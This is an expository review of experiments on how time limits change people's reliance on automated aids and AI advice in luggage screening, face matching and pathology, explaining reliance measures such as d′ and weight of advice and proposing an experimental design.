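The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of trials on which the person's answer matches the aid's. Its weakness is that two independent judges often agree. In the earlier example, the aid is right on 90% of bags, and the officer alone is right on 84% with nine seconds and 76% with four and a half. If she ignored the aid, she would still agree with it whenever both were right or both were wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 77% of bags with the longer limit and 71% with the shorter. So if an experimenter finds 80% agreement at both limits, the officer probably depended on the aid more with the shorter one.

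When people give a first answer before seeing the advice, the experimenter can restrict the analysis to trials where the advice contradicted it. The measures in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) include accuracy on trials where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) measures how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong. Under-reliance lowers the first rate and over-reliance lowers the second.

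For yes-or-no tasks, experimenters calculate d′ and the response criterion from two rates. The hit rate is the share of dangerous bags the officer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags she stops. Each is converted into a z-score, its position on the normal curve in standard deviations. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), and c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)],

where c is the criterion. If she stops 80% of dangerous bags and 10% of harmless ones, the z-scores are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. A positive c means that she is reluctant to stop bags. The difference between c with and without a red frame is the gap between her two lines.

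If the officer stops every dangerous bag, the z-score of her hit rate is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a hit and one trial before calculating the rate, so 30 hits out of 30 become 30.5 out of 31, with a z-score of 2.1. With only ten dangerous bags, a perfect score gives a z-score of 1.7. Short experiments therefore limit how high d′ can go, and a condition can look worse just because it has fewer trials.

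Some aids give a number instead of a verdict. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate, with half of the images in each session under a time limit. A common measure for such tasks is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I),

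where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because it divides by zero. When the two are close, it can give extreme values. A pathologist who says 58%, sees advice of 60% and ends on 63% has a weight of 2.5. Researchers often truncate such values to between 0 and 1, which can hide strong reactions to advice. Another version keeps every value in that range by dividing the size of the change, |F − I|, by |F − A| + |F − I|, but it doesn't show whether the person moved towards or away from the advice. Someone who moves from 40% to 35% after seeing advice of 60% scores 0.17, the same as someone who moves a sixth of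 the way towards the advice.

Rosbach and colleagues also used regression, which treats the final estimate as a weighted sum of the initial estimate and the advice and finds the weights that fit best. This avoids the division, but the two-week gap creates another problem. A pathologist's first estimate is partly noise, and the AI's figure contains information about the true percentage, so the AI's figure would help to predict her second estimate even if she had never seen it. All participants had the AI's help the second time, so the regression can't separate this effect from real use of the advice. A comparison group that made both estimates alone would have made it possible to separate them.

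Studies divide the number of times people accept wrong advice by different totals, so their rates can't be compared without checking the denominators. Rosbach and colleagues counted cases in which a correct first estimate became incorrect after wrong advice, and divided them by all aided estimates. Suppose that in 20 of 100 aided estimates a person is right at first and the AI is wrong, and that she accepts the wrong advice in five of them. Her rate is 5% by their method, but 25% if we divide by the 20 cases in which she could have made this mistake. Swaroop and colleagues instead divided by the number of trials on which the AI's recommendation was wrong or second-best.

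Recording whether someone accepts or rejects a single answer doesn't adequately describe hours of work with an AI tool. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recorded programmers building web applications with a time limit of either one hour or four hours. They split each person's work into steps and simulated how many steps an average person would have needed without the tool. If the work took six steps and would have taken ten without the tool, the score is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. To test the measure, they assumed that people rely more on tools when hurried and checked that the score was higher with the one-hour limit. Because the test assumes that hurry increases reliance, a higher score isn't independent evidence that it does.

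### Measuring reliance from search and latency

The mouse-over display in the luggage experiment helps to distinguish blind reliance from verified reliance. Participants saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second, and then a grey cover hid all but a small window, about 6% of the picture, which they moved with the mouse. The computer recorded how much of the picture they uncovered. When someone answers without uncovering anything, the experimenter comes close to observing blind reliance directly. The task is unnatural, though, because people can't notice anything outside the window and moving a mouse is slower than moving the eyes.

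Latency is more informative when the experimenter separates trials on which people agreed with the aid from trials on which they overrode it, and divides each group by whether the aid was right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* also measured the time people spent on their first decision separately from the time they spent considering the advice. Two people can take the same total time even if one takes a long first look and hurries through the advice while the other does the reverse.

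Average latencies can mislead because an aid can shorten them without changing how the officer inspects the bag. If she answers as soon as she has either reached her own verdict or taken in the aid's, she will be faster on average than with either source alone. Yamani and McCarley (2016), in *Workload Capacity*, therefore used the workload-capacity coefficient, which is based on the whole distribution of latencies.

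The calculation begins with S(t), the share of trials still unanswered at time t, which gives H(t) = −ln S(t). *Merging the Psychophysical Function With Response Times for Auditory Detection*, a study of hearing, states the coefficient as

C(t) = H_AB(t) / [H_A(t) + H_B(t)].

Here A and B are two sources of information, each used alone, and AB is both together. For the officer, A is the bag without an aid, and B is the red or green signal without a bag. Suppose that after two seconds she has answered 40% of trials with the bag alone and 50% with the signal alone. The unanswered shares are 0.6 and 0.5, so H_A is 0.51 and H_B is 0.69, which add up to 1.20. If she processed both sources in parallel and neither affected the other, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of trials would be unanswered when she had both, and C would be 1. If only 20% are unanswered, H_AB is 1.61 and C is 1.34, so she is faster than she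 would be with two independent sources. If 40% are unanswered, C is 0.76, and the sources interfere with each other.

This version fits someone who answers on whichever source comes first, but Yamani and McCarley also used one for a person who waits for both. After two seconds, the benchmark for the person who waits is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of trials answered, compared with 70% for the person who doesn't. Comparing a person's actual latencies with both benchmarks helps to show whether she lets the aid answer for her or waits to check it. Zinn, Yamani and colleagues (2018) report in *Assessment Function Analysis of Human-Automation Team Performance* that a later capacity analysis by Yamani and McCarley found that people delayed their responses when the task was difficult.

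Zhang and colleagues compared aided with unaided decisions but had no condition with the aid's signal alone. They took the logarithm of the share of trials answered by time t, and divided its value without the aid by its value with the aid. If 40% of trials are answered by time t without the aid and 50% with it, the ratio is −0.92/−0.69 = 1.32, and values above 1 again mean that the aid speeds people up. A value of 1 could mean either that a person ignores the aid or that they use it only to be more accurate, as Strickland and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

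The coefficient also needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,200 trials from each person over three hours. Researchers often calculate the coefficient from correct answers only, as in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and workload capacity*. This excludes every trial on which someone made a mistake by following the aid.

### How designs mislead

Under a deadline, some trials end without an answer, and how experimenters treat these trials can change the result. Suppose an officer agrees with the aid on 72 bags out of 100, overrides it on 8 and runs out of time on 20. Dropping the missed trials gives 90% agreement (72 of 80). But people tend to be slow when they override, so many of the missed trials may be unfinished overrides, and the true agreement rate could be as low as 72%.

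In the luggage experiment, a missed deadline counted as a "no weapon" answer, which was scored as correct for a harmless bag and as a miss for a dangerous one. The greater reluctance to report weapons under the tighter limit may therefore be partly due to people running out of time. The analysis of response times kept only 73.7% of trials because it excluded mistakes, missed deadlines, and very fast or very slow answers.

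Excluding participants can cause a similar problem. The luggage researchers excluded three people, all with the five-second limit, because in the second half of the session they either gave no answers or answered without uncovering any of the picture. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 participants in one experiment because they did worse than chance when the reliable aid gave wrong advice on hard shapes. These people may have stopped paying attention, but they may also have been the ones who relied on the aid most, in which case the exclusions removed the behaviour under study.

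A time limit may also be too loose to matter, or may constrain participants only in some cases. Participants with ten seconds per bag took about three seconds on average to find a weapon and six and a half to decide there was none. Cutting the limit to five seconds thus left most people enough time for a typical bag with a weapon but not for a typical bag without one. The researchers suggest that earlier experiments found more reliance on the aid under time pressure partly because their limits were much tighter.

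Another reason they offer is that the aid was no better than the people. It was right on 85% of bags, and participants working alone were right on 88%. Following it more closely would not have helped them, so the experiment gives little evidence about how hurried people treat a good aid. The comparison can also change with the time limit, since an aid that is worse than a person with plenty of time can be about as good as the same person in a hurry. Averaged over trials with and without the aid, participants were right on 90% of bags with ten seconds and 84% with five.

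A higher agreement rate does not by itself show over-reliance, since even the ideal officer agrees with the aid more when she has less time. There may also be little data on the errors that matter. In the luggage experiment, the aid missed one weapon near the end of each block of 60 bags. Each person had two aided blocks, and so only two chances to catch a weapon the aid had missed.

Experimenters sometimes treat a long latency as a sign of effort, which can mislead them when items differ in difficulty. Suppose the officer takes two seconds on an easy bag and six on a hard one, whether or not she follows the aid. She follows it blindly on 10% of easy bags and 60% of hard ones. With 50 bags of each kind, the bags on which she defers take 5.4 seconds on average, and the ones she judges herself take 3.2. She appears to think harder before deferring only because she defers more often on the bags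 that take longer. Comparing responses to the same bag avoids this error.

Finally, people's behaviour changes during an experiment. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students used a 95% reliable aid in two sessions, which covered all four combinations of hurried and unhurried. Those hurried in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had more time. Reversing the order for half of the participants doesn't solve this, because a hurried first session affects the second in a way that an unhurried one may not. Time on task matters too. Wohleber et al. (2019) found that people watching several drones depended less on the automation as the session went on. If the tight limit always came last, this decline could cancel out an increase in dependence caused by the limit.

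### A sample design

The following proposal uses the officer's task to vary decision time and action time separately. The numbers are illustrative.

A participant holds down two keys while an X-ray image of a bag is on the screen. She releases the left key to choose a search or the right key to let the bag through. Releasing a key ends decision time and starts action time. The image vanishes immediately, and she can't change her choice. She then slides the bag to the table for that choice, and the program limits the bag's speed so that this takes either one second or four. The bag must arrive before the time budget runs out.

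| Time budget | Action time | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| 7 s | 4 s | 3 s |
| 7 s | 1 s | 6 s |
| 10 s | 4 s | 6 s |

If reliance depends only on the time left to decide, the first two rows should give the same result, and so should the last two. The two middle rows have the same total time, so any difference between them comes from how that time is divided.

Sixty people always have three seconds to decide and another sixty always have six, so habits formed under the shorter limit can't carry over to the longer one. Everyone works with both action times, one in each half of the session, and half of the people start with the longer one. Each half of the session has 100 bags with the aid and 60 without, in separate blocks whose order also varies between people. Each person therefore checks 320 bags, which takes about an hour at most, plus practice. Half of the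 bags contain a weapon. The aid is right on 80% of the bags with weapons and 80% of those without, so in each half of the session it misses ten weapons and wrongly flags ten harmless bags.

A separate group first does the task without the aid and at their own pace. The three-second limit should be shorter than most of their times, and the six-second limit longer than nearly all of them. The images should be hard enough that people working without the aid are right on fewer than 80% of bags at either limit. The experimenter reports missed deadlines as a separate category, and participants say after each block whether they had enough time.

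The experiment measures reliance by the difference between each person's criteria with and without a red frame, the share of the aid's mistakes that she corrects, and the share of its correct answers that she rejects. To measure responsibility, the program stops the clock after 12 of the aided bags in each half and shows whether the decision was right. Participants then rate on a seven-point scale how much their decision contributed to the outcome and, separately, how responsible they feel for it. The 12 bags are the same for everybody, and the aid is wrong on six of them. Because hurried people will make more mistakes, the analysis has to compare ratings for equally good or bad outcomes. The experimenter can also use Douer and Meyer's method to calculate measured responsibility from the choices on the 100 aided bags.

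The design would detect only fairly large effects of decision time. If people's true rates of correcting the aid have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each person has 20 mistakes to correct in each half, 60 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people.

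## What does a tighter time limit do to reliance in detection tasks?

In a detection task, a person searches an image for a target, such as a knife in a suitcase, and says whether it is there. Two research groups have run most of the experiments on how shorter time limits affect people who do this with an aid. Stephen Rice and colleagues in New Mexico found that people depended more on the aid when hurried, and that this improved their performance if the aid was good. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in Berlin found that an aid sometimes protects people from the effects of hurry, but they report no case in which hurry improved performance.

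### Drone operators who followed the aid

Liu et al. (2017), in *UAV Reliability and Time Pressure Effects on Performance and Workload*, review research in which time pressure raised drone operators' workload and lowered their performance, particularly in tasks that were already stressful, such as finding targets. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found an exception. Their participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task using a diagnostic aid, and the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time participants had to evaluate its recommendations. Participants with less time were more likely to depend on the aid. This extra dependence improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made their performance worse when it was unreliable.

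The improvement is odd because people who look for less time see less. Even the airport officer who made the best possible use of her aid lost accuracy when her time was halved. A tighter time limit can improve accuracy only for people who use the aid badly when they have plenty of time. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, people tended to comply with the aid and did as well as it or better.

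Suppose the officer ignores the 90% aid when she has nine seconds, and is right on 84% of bags. If a shorter limit makes her follow the aid every time, she is right on 90%. With an aid that is right on only 60% of bags, the same change would lower her accuracy from 84% to 60%. A switch from ignoring the aid to following it could therefore produce both of the results that Rice and colleagues found. But part of the loss with the unreliable aid may come from seeing less of each bag in the shorter time, which would lower her accuracy from 84% to 76% even if she ignored the aid at both limits. Blind following also can't explain why some hurried people beat the aid, because it can at best match the aid's own accuracy. Those people must have overridden some of the aid's mistakes.

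Rice and David Trafimow later attributed the benefit to consistency in *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012). Suppose that, with plenty of time, the officer follows a 95% reliable aid on four bags in five, chosen at random, and uses her own judgement, which is 84% accurate, on the rest. She is right on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 84% = 92.8% of bags. If hurry makes her follow the aid every time, she is right on 95%. She gains only because she was overriding the aid at random. Had she overridden it only when she could plainly see a weapon, following it every time would have made her less accurate.

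*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* showed that people can keep complying with an aid after the time pressure ends. Students who had worked under time pressure in the first session did equally well in the second whether or not they were still under pressure, and the researchers concluded that the students had learned that complying helped.

Rice and colleagues (the 2009 drone study) suggest that time pressure could help people who depend too little on very reliable systems. This is risky because a person who has learned to follow every recommendation no longer catches the aid's mistakes, and the habit would do harm if the aid later became less reliable. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, a study of people managing uninhabited vehicles, instead treat time pressure as a threat to the accurate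 use of an aid.

The benefit also depends on how hard the target is to find. Tunstall and Rice varied both this difficulty and the time pressure, and found that complying under pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. This makes sense, because a person who finds nearly every target alone has little to gain from an aid. Tunstall, Rice and others kept to this conclusion a year later in *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance*.

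### Luggage and medical images

In two Berlin experiments, reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen X-ray images of luggage under time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had an aid of low reliability. In the first experiment, the advice came before people inspected the bag, and the shorter limit made their performance worse whether or not they had an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection and before the final decision, and the shorter limit hurt only the people working alone. The shorter limit didn't improve anyone's overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

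The second result doesn't necessarily mean that hurried people relied more on the aid, because an aid should reduce the effect of a short limit even for someone whose attitude to it never changes. When the officer's time is halved, her accuracy falls by eight percentage points if she works alone and by two if she makes the best use of a 90% aid, although she gives the aid the same weight at both limits. So the surprising result is the one from the first experiment, in which people did worse under the shorter limit even with a highly reliable aid and can't have benefited much from it.

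In Rieger and Manzey's study with simulated medical images, an aid again protected sensitivity from time pressure. When participants worked alone, their sensitivity was lower under the shorter limit. With a highly reliable aid it was not, whether the limit changed from trial to trial or from block to block. Participants uncovered less of the image under the shorter limit, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as evidence that participants followed recommendations without checking them thoroughly. That is a reasonable explanation of the reduction with the aid, but the reduction under time pressure is harder to interpret, because people with less time will search less even if their view of the aid stays the same. At both limits, participants' sensitivity with the aid was lower than the aid's own.

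*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports on 45 novices, after exclusions, of whom 24 had ten seconds per bag and 21 had five. Each judged 240 bags, half of them with an aid that was right 85% of the time. The figures below are averages over bags with and without the aid.

| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on bags with a weapon | 94% | 85% |
| Correct on bags without one | 86% | 82% |
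| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Response time (correct answers) | 4.8 s | 3.2 s |
| Share of the picture uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% |

Hurried participants moved the window over the picture faster but still missed more weapons. They uncovered about as much of the picture as the others when a bag contained a weapon, but gave up sooner when it didn't, so they passed bags as harmless on less evidence.

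The researchers found no significant evidence that having the aid changed the effect of the time limit on accuracy, sensitivity, response time or the amount searched. With only about twenty people at each limit, they could have missed a modest difference, but they should have detected a wholesale switch to following the aid.

Participants in this experiment seem to have used a different shortcut at both time limits, looking first where weapons usually appeared. In each half of the session, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the picture. With five seconds, participants were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere. With ten seconds, there was no difference. The researchers suggest that time pressure made the search more heuristic, but the response times point to a simpler explanation. Participants found weapons in the usual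 quarter about a third of a second sooner than elsewhere, and the time limit had no significant effect on this advantage, so the five-second deadline probably just cut off the search before they reached the rest of the picture.

### Whether the aid had anything to add

The aid in the mouse-over experiment was slightly less accurate than participants working alone, so on average they had little reason to follow it more closely. Its accuracy was low for its sensitivity because it was set to flag bags readily, and so raised many false alarms. On a measure of sensitivity, a variant of d′ that allows for different amounts of variation in harmless and dangerous bags, the aid scored 2.59, participants with ten seconds scored 2.81, and participants with five seconds scored 1.96. The hurried participants therefore had good reason to give the aid more weight, but there is no sign that they did.

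An aid can also be useful without being better than the person, if its mistakes are mostly of one kind. In each block of 60 bags, this aid gave a red signal for 29 of the 30 bags with weapons and 8 of the 30 without. Its red signals were therefore right 78% of the time (29 of 37), and its green signals 96% of the time (22 of 23). A participant could have accepted every green signal and judged only the red bags herself.

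Working alone, participants were right on about 90% of bags with weapons and 87% of those without. At those rates, participants following this rule would recognise 26 of the 29 flagged weapons, let through the 22 green harmless bags and correctly clear 7 of the 8 red ones. That makes 55 correct answers out of 60, or nearly 92%. The calculation assumes that the bags the aid wrongly flagged were no harder than the others, and it averages over the two time limits.

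Participants with the aid were right on only 86.3% of bags, two points fewer than without it. They caught about 90% of the weapons either way, but their accuracy on harmless bags fell from about 87% to 83% because they accepted some of the aid's false alarms. They made some use of its green signals, ending their searches of harmless bags sooner and uncovering less of the picture. But they were not told that the green signals deserved more trust than the red ones, only that the aid might miss a threat or indicate one that wasn't there. Their only feedback was the percentage of correct answers after each block.

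So participants could gain from using the aid. Someone following the rule would miss about one more weapon in each block than a participant working alone, but would raise about three fewer false alarms. The experiment scored both mistakes equally. An airport would not, so it might not want that trade-off.

The quality of the aid therefore explains only part of the disagreement between the two research groups. By comparing reliable and unreliable aids, Rice and colleagues showed that an aid's quality determines whether depending on it more is helpful. But quality doesn't determine whether people will depend on the aid more when they are hurried. In the first luggage experiment, people with a highly reliable aid would have done better by depending on it more under the shorter limit, yet their performance still fell.

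Search difficulty fits the pattern better. The bags in the mouse-over experiment were complex, but the weapons had little overlapping them and appeared from an easy angle. Tunstall and Rice's finding implies that complying with the aid under time pressure should help least when weapons are this easy to see.

### A recent test with faces

In Hua, Hancock and Carragher's *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), 129 participants recruited online decided whether two photographs showed the same person. As in the luggage experiments, they made a yes-or-no judgement from an image with an aid's help, but they had no target to search for. They saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, and after the faces disappeared they could take as long as they liked to answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer.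 The experimenters had told them, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3% of trials.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answer correct | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Trials on which people changed their answer | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |
| First errors that they corrected | 44% | 45% | 42% |

The advice helped at every time limit, but significantly more at two seconds than at ten. Participants also changed their answers significantly more often at two seconds. The researchers conclude that time pressure increased reliance, but note that hurried participants had more reason to change their answers because their first answers were worse.

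The last row of the table, calculated from the other three, separates these two effects. With two seconds, participants changed 17.7% of their answers and gained 14.8 points in accuracy. The first figure is the sum of the errors they corrected and the errors they introduced, and the second is the difference, so they corrected an error on 16.3% of trials and introduced one on 1.5%. They had made errors on 37.2% of trials, so they corrected 44% of them. With ten seconds, the same calculation gives 42%. Participants therefore accepted more corrections when hurried mainly because they had made more errors, and were barely more willing to accept a correction.

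This supports the idea that weaker evidence alone can raise reliance. The time limit applied only to looking, not to deciding, so people had little reason to lower their threshold for answering or use a rule of thumb to save time. The experiment doesn't show what people would do if they also had to answer quickly.

People in the face experiment would have done much better if they had trusted the advice more. Accepting every verdict would have made them right on 92.3% of trials, but no group got above 80%. People also trusted advice too little in the Berlin experiments and, when they had plenty of time, in Rice and Keller's study.

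The researchers expected hurried participants to also accept more of the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from their first answer to their final one by 44% of its starting value with a two-second limit, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. The differences between time limits were not significant. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real increase.

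The researchers had already run an experiment with an easier face test, which they preregistered by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The results went in the predicted direction but were not significant, despite a large sample. They suspect that the test was too easy, because participants were unexpectedly accurate before they saw the advice. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and a sceptic might count the two experiments as one success and one failure. However, the explanation agrees with Tunstall and Rice, who found the smaller benefit with the easier targets.

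### Advice before or after the search

Rieger and Manzey's two luggage experiments gave opposite results for aided people and differed in when the advice appeared. The mouse-over and face experiments fit the same pattern.

| Experiment | When the advice appeared | Effect of the shorter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Luggage, first experiment (Rieger and Manzey) | Before the search | Worse performance with and without the aid |
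| Luggage with the mouse-over display | Before the search | Worse performance with and without the aid |
| Luggage, second experiment (Rieger and Manzey) | After the search | Worse performance only without the aid |
| Faces | After a first answer | 4.8 points lost on first answers, 2.2 on final answers |

Rieger and Manzey conclude from their luggage experiments that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment. One possible reason is that early advice replaces part of the search. In the mouse-over experiment, participants with the aid stopped searching harmless bags sooner, so they had the aid's information but gathered less of their own. Advice that arrives after the search cannot shorten it, so people have the aid's information as well as their own.

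Another reason may be that people who have already looked know how sure they are. In the face experiment, when the system was right, participants switched to its answer on 30% of trials if they had said they were guessing, 16% if they had said "probably" and 7% if they had said "definitely". These are shares of all such trials, including those on which the person already agreed with the system. A short look leaves more people guessing, so late advice will most influence the judgements that hurry has damaged most. But confidence was an imperfect guide, because participants switched to wrong answers about as often (33% of trials when they had been guessing and 7% when they had been certain), and 26% of their "definitely" answers were wrong before they saw the advice.

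Late advice does not generally make people rely more on an aid. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) compared advice shown with the faces to advice shown later. Delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. If that holds for luggage, late advice protects hurried people because they have already searched the bag properly, not because they defer to the advice.

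The order of advice is also unlikely to be the only difference that matters. The luggage experiments with early and late advice were run separately with different participants, so other differences between them could have contributed. The order also does not explain why Rice and colleagues found an improvement under time pressure, while the Berlin experiments found at best no loss.

### Very tight limits and learned habits

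Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey point out that the earlier American experiments used much tighter time limits, and their own data are consistent with that difference mattering. On the bags they judged correctly, hurried participants took about two and a half seconds when there was a weapon and four when there wasn't, so they usually finished looking with time left over and had no need to let the aid decide.

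The two-second limit in the face experiment was comparatively tight, since people who take as long as they like need five or six seconds for such judgements. Reliance rose there, though mostly because participants' first answers were worse. It is still unclear whether a limit has to be severe before people give up their own search and follow the aid. An experiment could test this by using four or five limits in the same task, from one that prevents any real search to one that hardly anyone notices. As the limit tightens, agreement with the aid should jump at some point if people switch strategy, but rise gradually if they only gather less evidence.

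Habit may also hide some of the effect. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage and medical-image experiments, everyone worked under both limits. If people learned to comply during the hurried trials and kept complying in the others, as the students in the retention study did, the difference between the limits would shrink. But the mouse-over experiment gave each person only one limit, and it also found no extra dependence on the aid under the shorter one. Carry-over could explain a small difference in the other Berlin experiments, but not why people did worse than a highly reliable aid under both limits, since people who had fully learned to comply would have matched it.

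## Do people follow AI advice more when they are hurried?

Newer AI systems give more complex advice than alarms or yes-or-no verdicts. It may be a percentage, a label with reasons attached or several paragraphs of text. Results only partly support the hypothesis that hurried people rely on such advice more, and in one experiment people followed the AI more when they had more time. Researchers often expect hurry to increase reliance, and *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), an experiment in which people had 15 or 4 seconds for each decision, started from that hypothesis.

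### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The most direct evidence comes from a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. All of them routinely worked with tissue samples, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. A genetic test needs a minimum share of tumour cells in the sample. If a pathologist wrongly judges that a sample has enough, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

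Rosbach and colleagues used real predictions from an AI model. They trained the model on one collection of images and used images from three collections in the experiment, so its estimates were accurate for about half of the images and far off for the rest. Participants saw the model's percentage next to the image, along with an example of a cell the model had classified as a tumour cell and one it had classified as harmless.

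In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) first calculated that a person needs about seven seconds just to enter an estimate. Pilot participants found this too short as a time limit, so the team chose ten seconds, the fastest pilot participant's average time per image. This limit should have made nearly everyone speed up. After seven and a half seconds the program blurred the image and the AI's advice, but it still accepted late answers, so the experiment lost no slow trials.

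| | No limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Confidence with the AI (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.63 |

The weight of advice used here is the version that always lies between 0 and 1. Its rise under the time limit was statistically significant (t(27) = 2.55, p = 0.017) and equal to about half a standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. The practical effect is small. If the AI's figure is 20 points away from a pathologist's own, a weight of 0.48 moves her 9.6 points towards it and a weight of 0.54 moves her 10.8. In the same data, experience appears to matter at least as much. Each step up a four-step scale of professional experience went with a weight about 0.06 lower, the same amount that the time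 limit added.

Three papers report this result, but all describe the same 28 people, so they are not independent evidence. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) reported weights of 0.49 and 0.55 in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, with a slightly stronger test result (t = 2.80). In the 2026 paper, the team left out the few cases in which the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all the same, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This probably explains the difference.

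In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, time pressure also appears to have weakened confirmation bias, the habit of favouring advice that matches what one already thinks. The researchers analysed final estimates that were off by more than five points, where the person and the AI had erred in the same direction. The further the AI's figure was from the person's first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the AI's figure. The slope was 0.65 without a time limit and 0.56 with one.

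But a person who averages two figures would produce such a slope too. If she always moves 35% of the way to the AI's figure, she always ends up 65% of the original distance away from it. A smaller slope therefore just means that hurried people moved closer to the AI's figure. The researchers recognise this problem and also tested whether people weighed nearby advice more heavily than distant advice. People did, but they did not run that test separately for hurried and unhurried estimates.

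### Two other explanations for the rise

Hurried pathologists had a good reason to rely more on the AI, because their own estimates were worse. When two estimates have independent errors, the best average weights each one in inverse proportion to its squared error. If 0.48 was the right weight for the AI when there was no time limit, the pathologists' squared error was then 0.48/0.52 = 0.92 times the AI's. The time limit raised the pathologists' average error by a factor of 15.29/13.55 = 1.13, and so their squared error by a factor of about 1.27. The ratio of squared errors becomes 0.92 × 1.27 = 1.17, and the best weight for the AI becomes 1.17/2.17 = 0.54, which is the weight the hurried pathologists gave it.

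The data are too uncertain for the closeness of the match to mean much. The rise in the pathologists' own error only just reached significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.045), and 0.48 may not have been the right weight. Still, the calculation shows that a rise of this size can occur without extra trust in the AI. Similarly, hurried people in the face-matching experiment accepted more corrections mainly because they had made more mistakes.

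The other explanation is that the measure itself goes up when people are less consistent. Because it ignores the direction of a move, it counts random changes of mind as use of the advice. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI. Her first estimate is 40%, the AI says 60%, and her second estimate differs from her first by 13.5 points, with up and down equally likely. She scores 0.68 if she goes up and 0.29 if she goes down, which averages 0.48. If hurry increases the difference to 15.3 points, the scores become 0.76 and 0.30, and the average rises to 0.53.

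This is an extreme case, and the real participants' smaller errors with the AI than without it show that they did use it. The team also fitted a regression, which does account for direction, and the AI's figure had a coefficient of 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. But when hurry makes people's first estimates more erratic, those estimates predict their final ones less well, which would also shift weight in the regression from the person's estimate to the AI's.

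### Hurry and wrong advice

Relying more on the AI would be harmful if it meant accepting more of its mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues counted accepted mistakes using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the share that one common method of DNA sequencing requires. A pathologist accepted wrong advice if her first estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off, the AI's was on the wrong side, and her final estimate moved to the wrong side.

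Participants moved to the AI's side of the cut-off in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. These moves corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38 new ones, even though the AI reduced the average error. Of the new mistakes, 19 were made with the time limit and 19 without it.

The equal counts are weak evidence about whether hurry makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. With counts this small, the true rate under the time limit could be anything from about half the unhurried rate to nearly twice it. The count also misses most of the ways in which wrong advice could do damage. If the true share is 60%, the AI estimates 80% and the pathologist moves from 60% to 70%, she has followed bad advice without coming near the cut-off. The time limit moved people only about one point further towards the AI in a typical disagreement, which would seldom push anyone across the cut-off, so we would expect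 equal counts even if the small rise in reliance is real.

The team also reports that accepted wrong advice led to larger errors under the time limit. In those 19 cases the final estimate was off by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 in the 19 unhurried ones. The errors varied so widely that the gap of 8.4 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, even if one treats all the cases as independent. The weight given to the AI in these cases was 0.65 under the time limit and 0.58 without it, a difference of less than one standard error. The researchers present these figures as description, without a significance test, because there were so few cases. Their abstract says only that hurry "appeared" to make the bias more severe.

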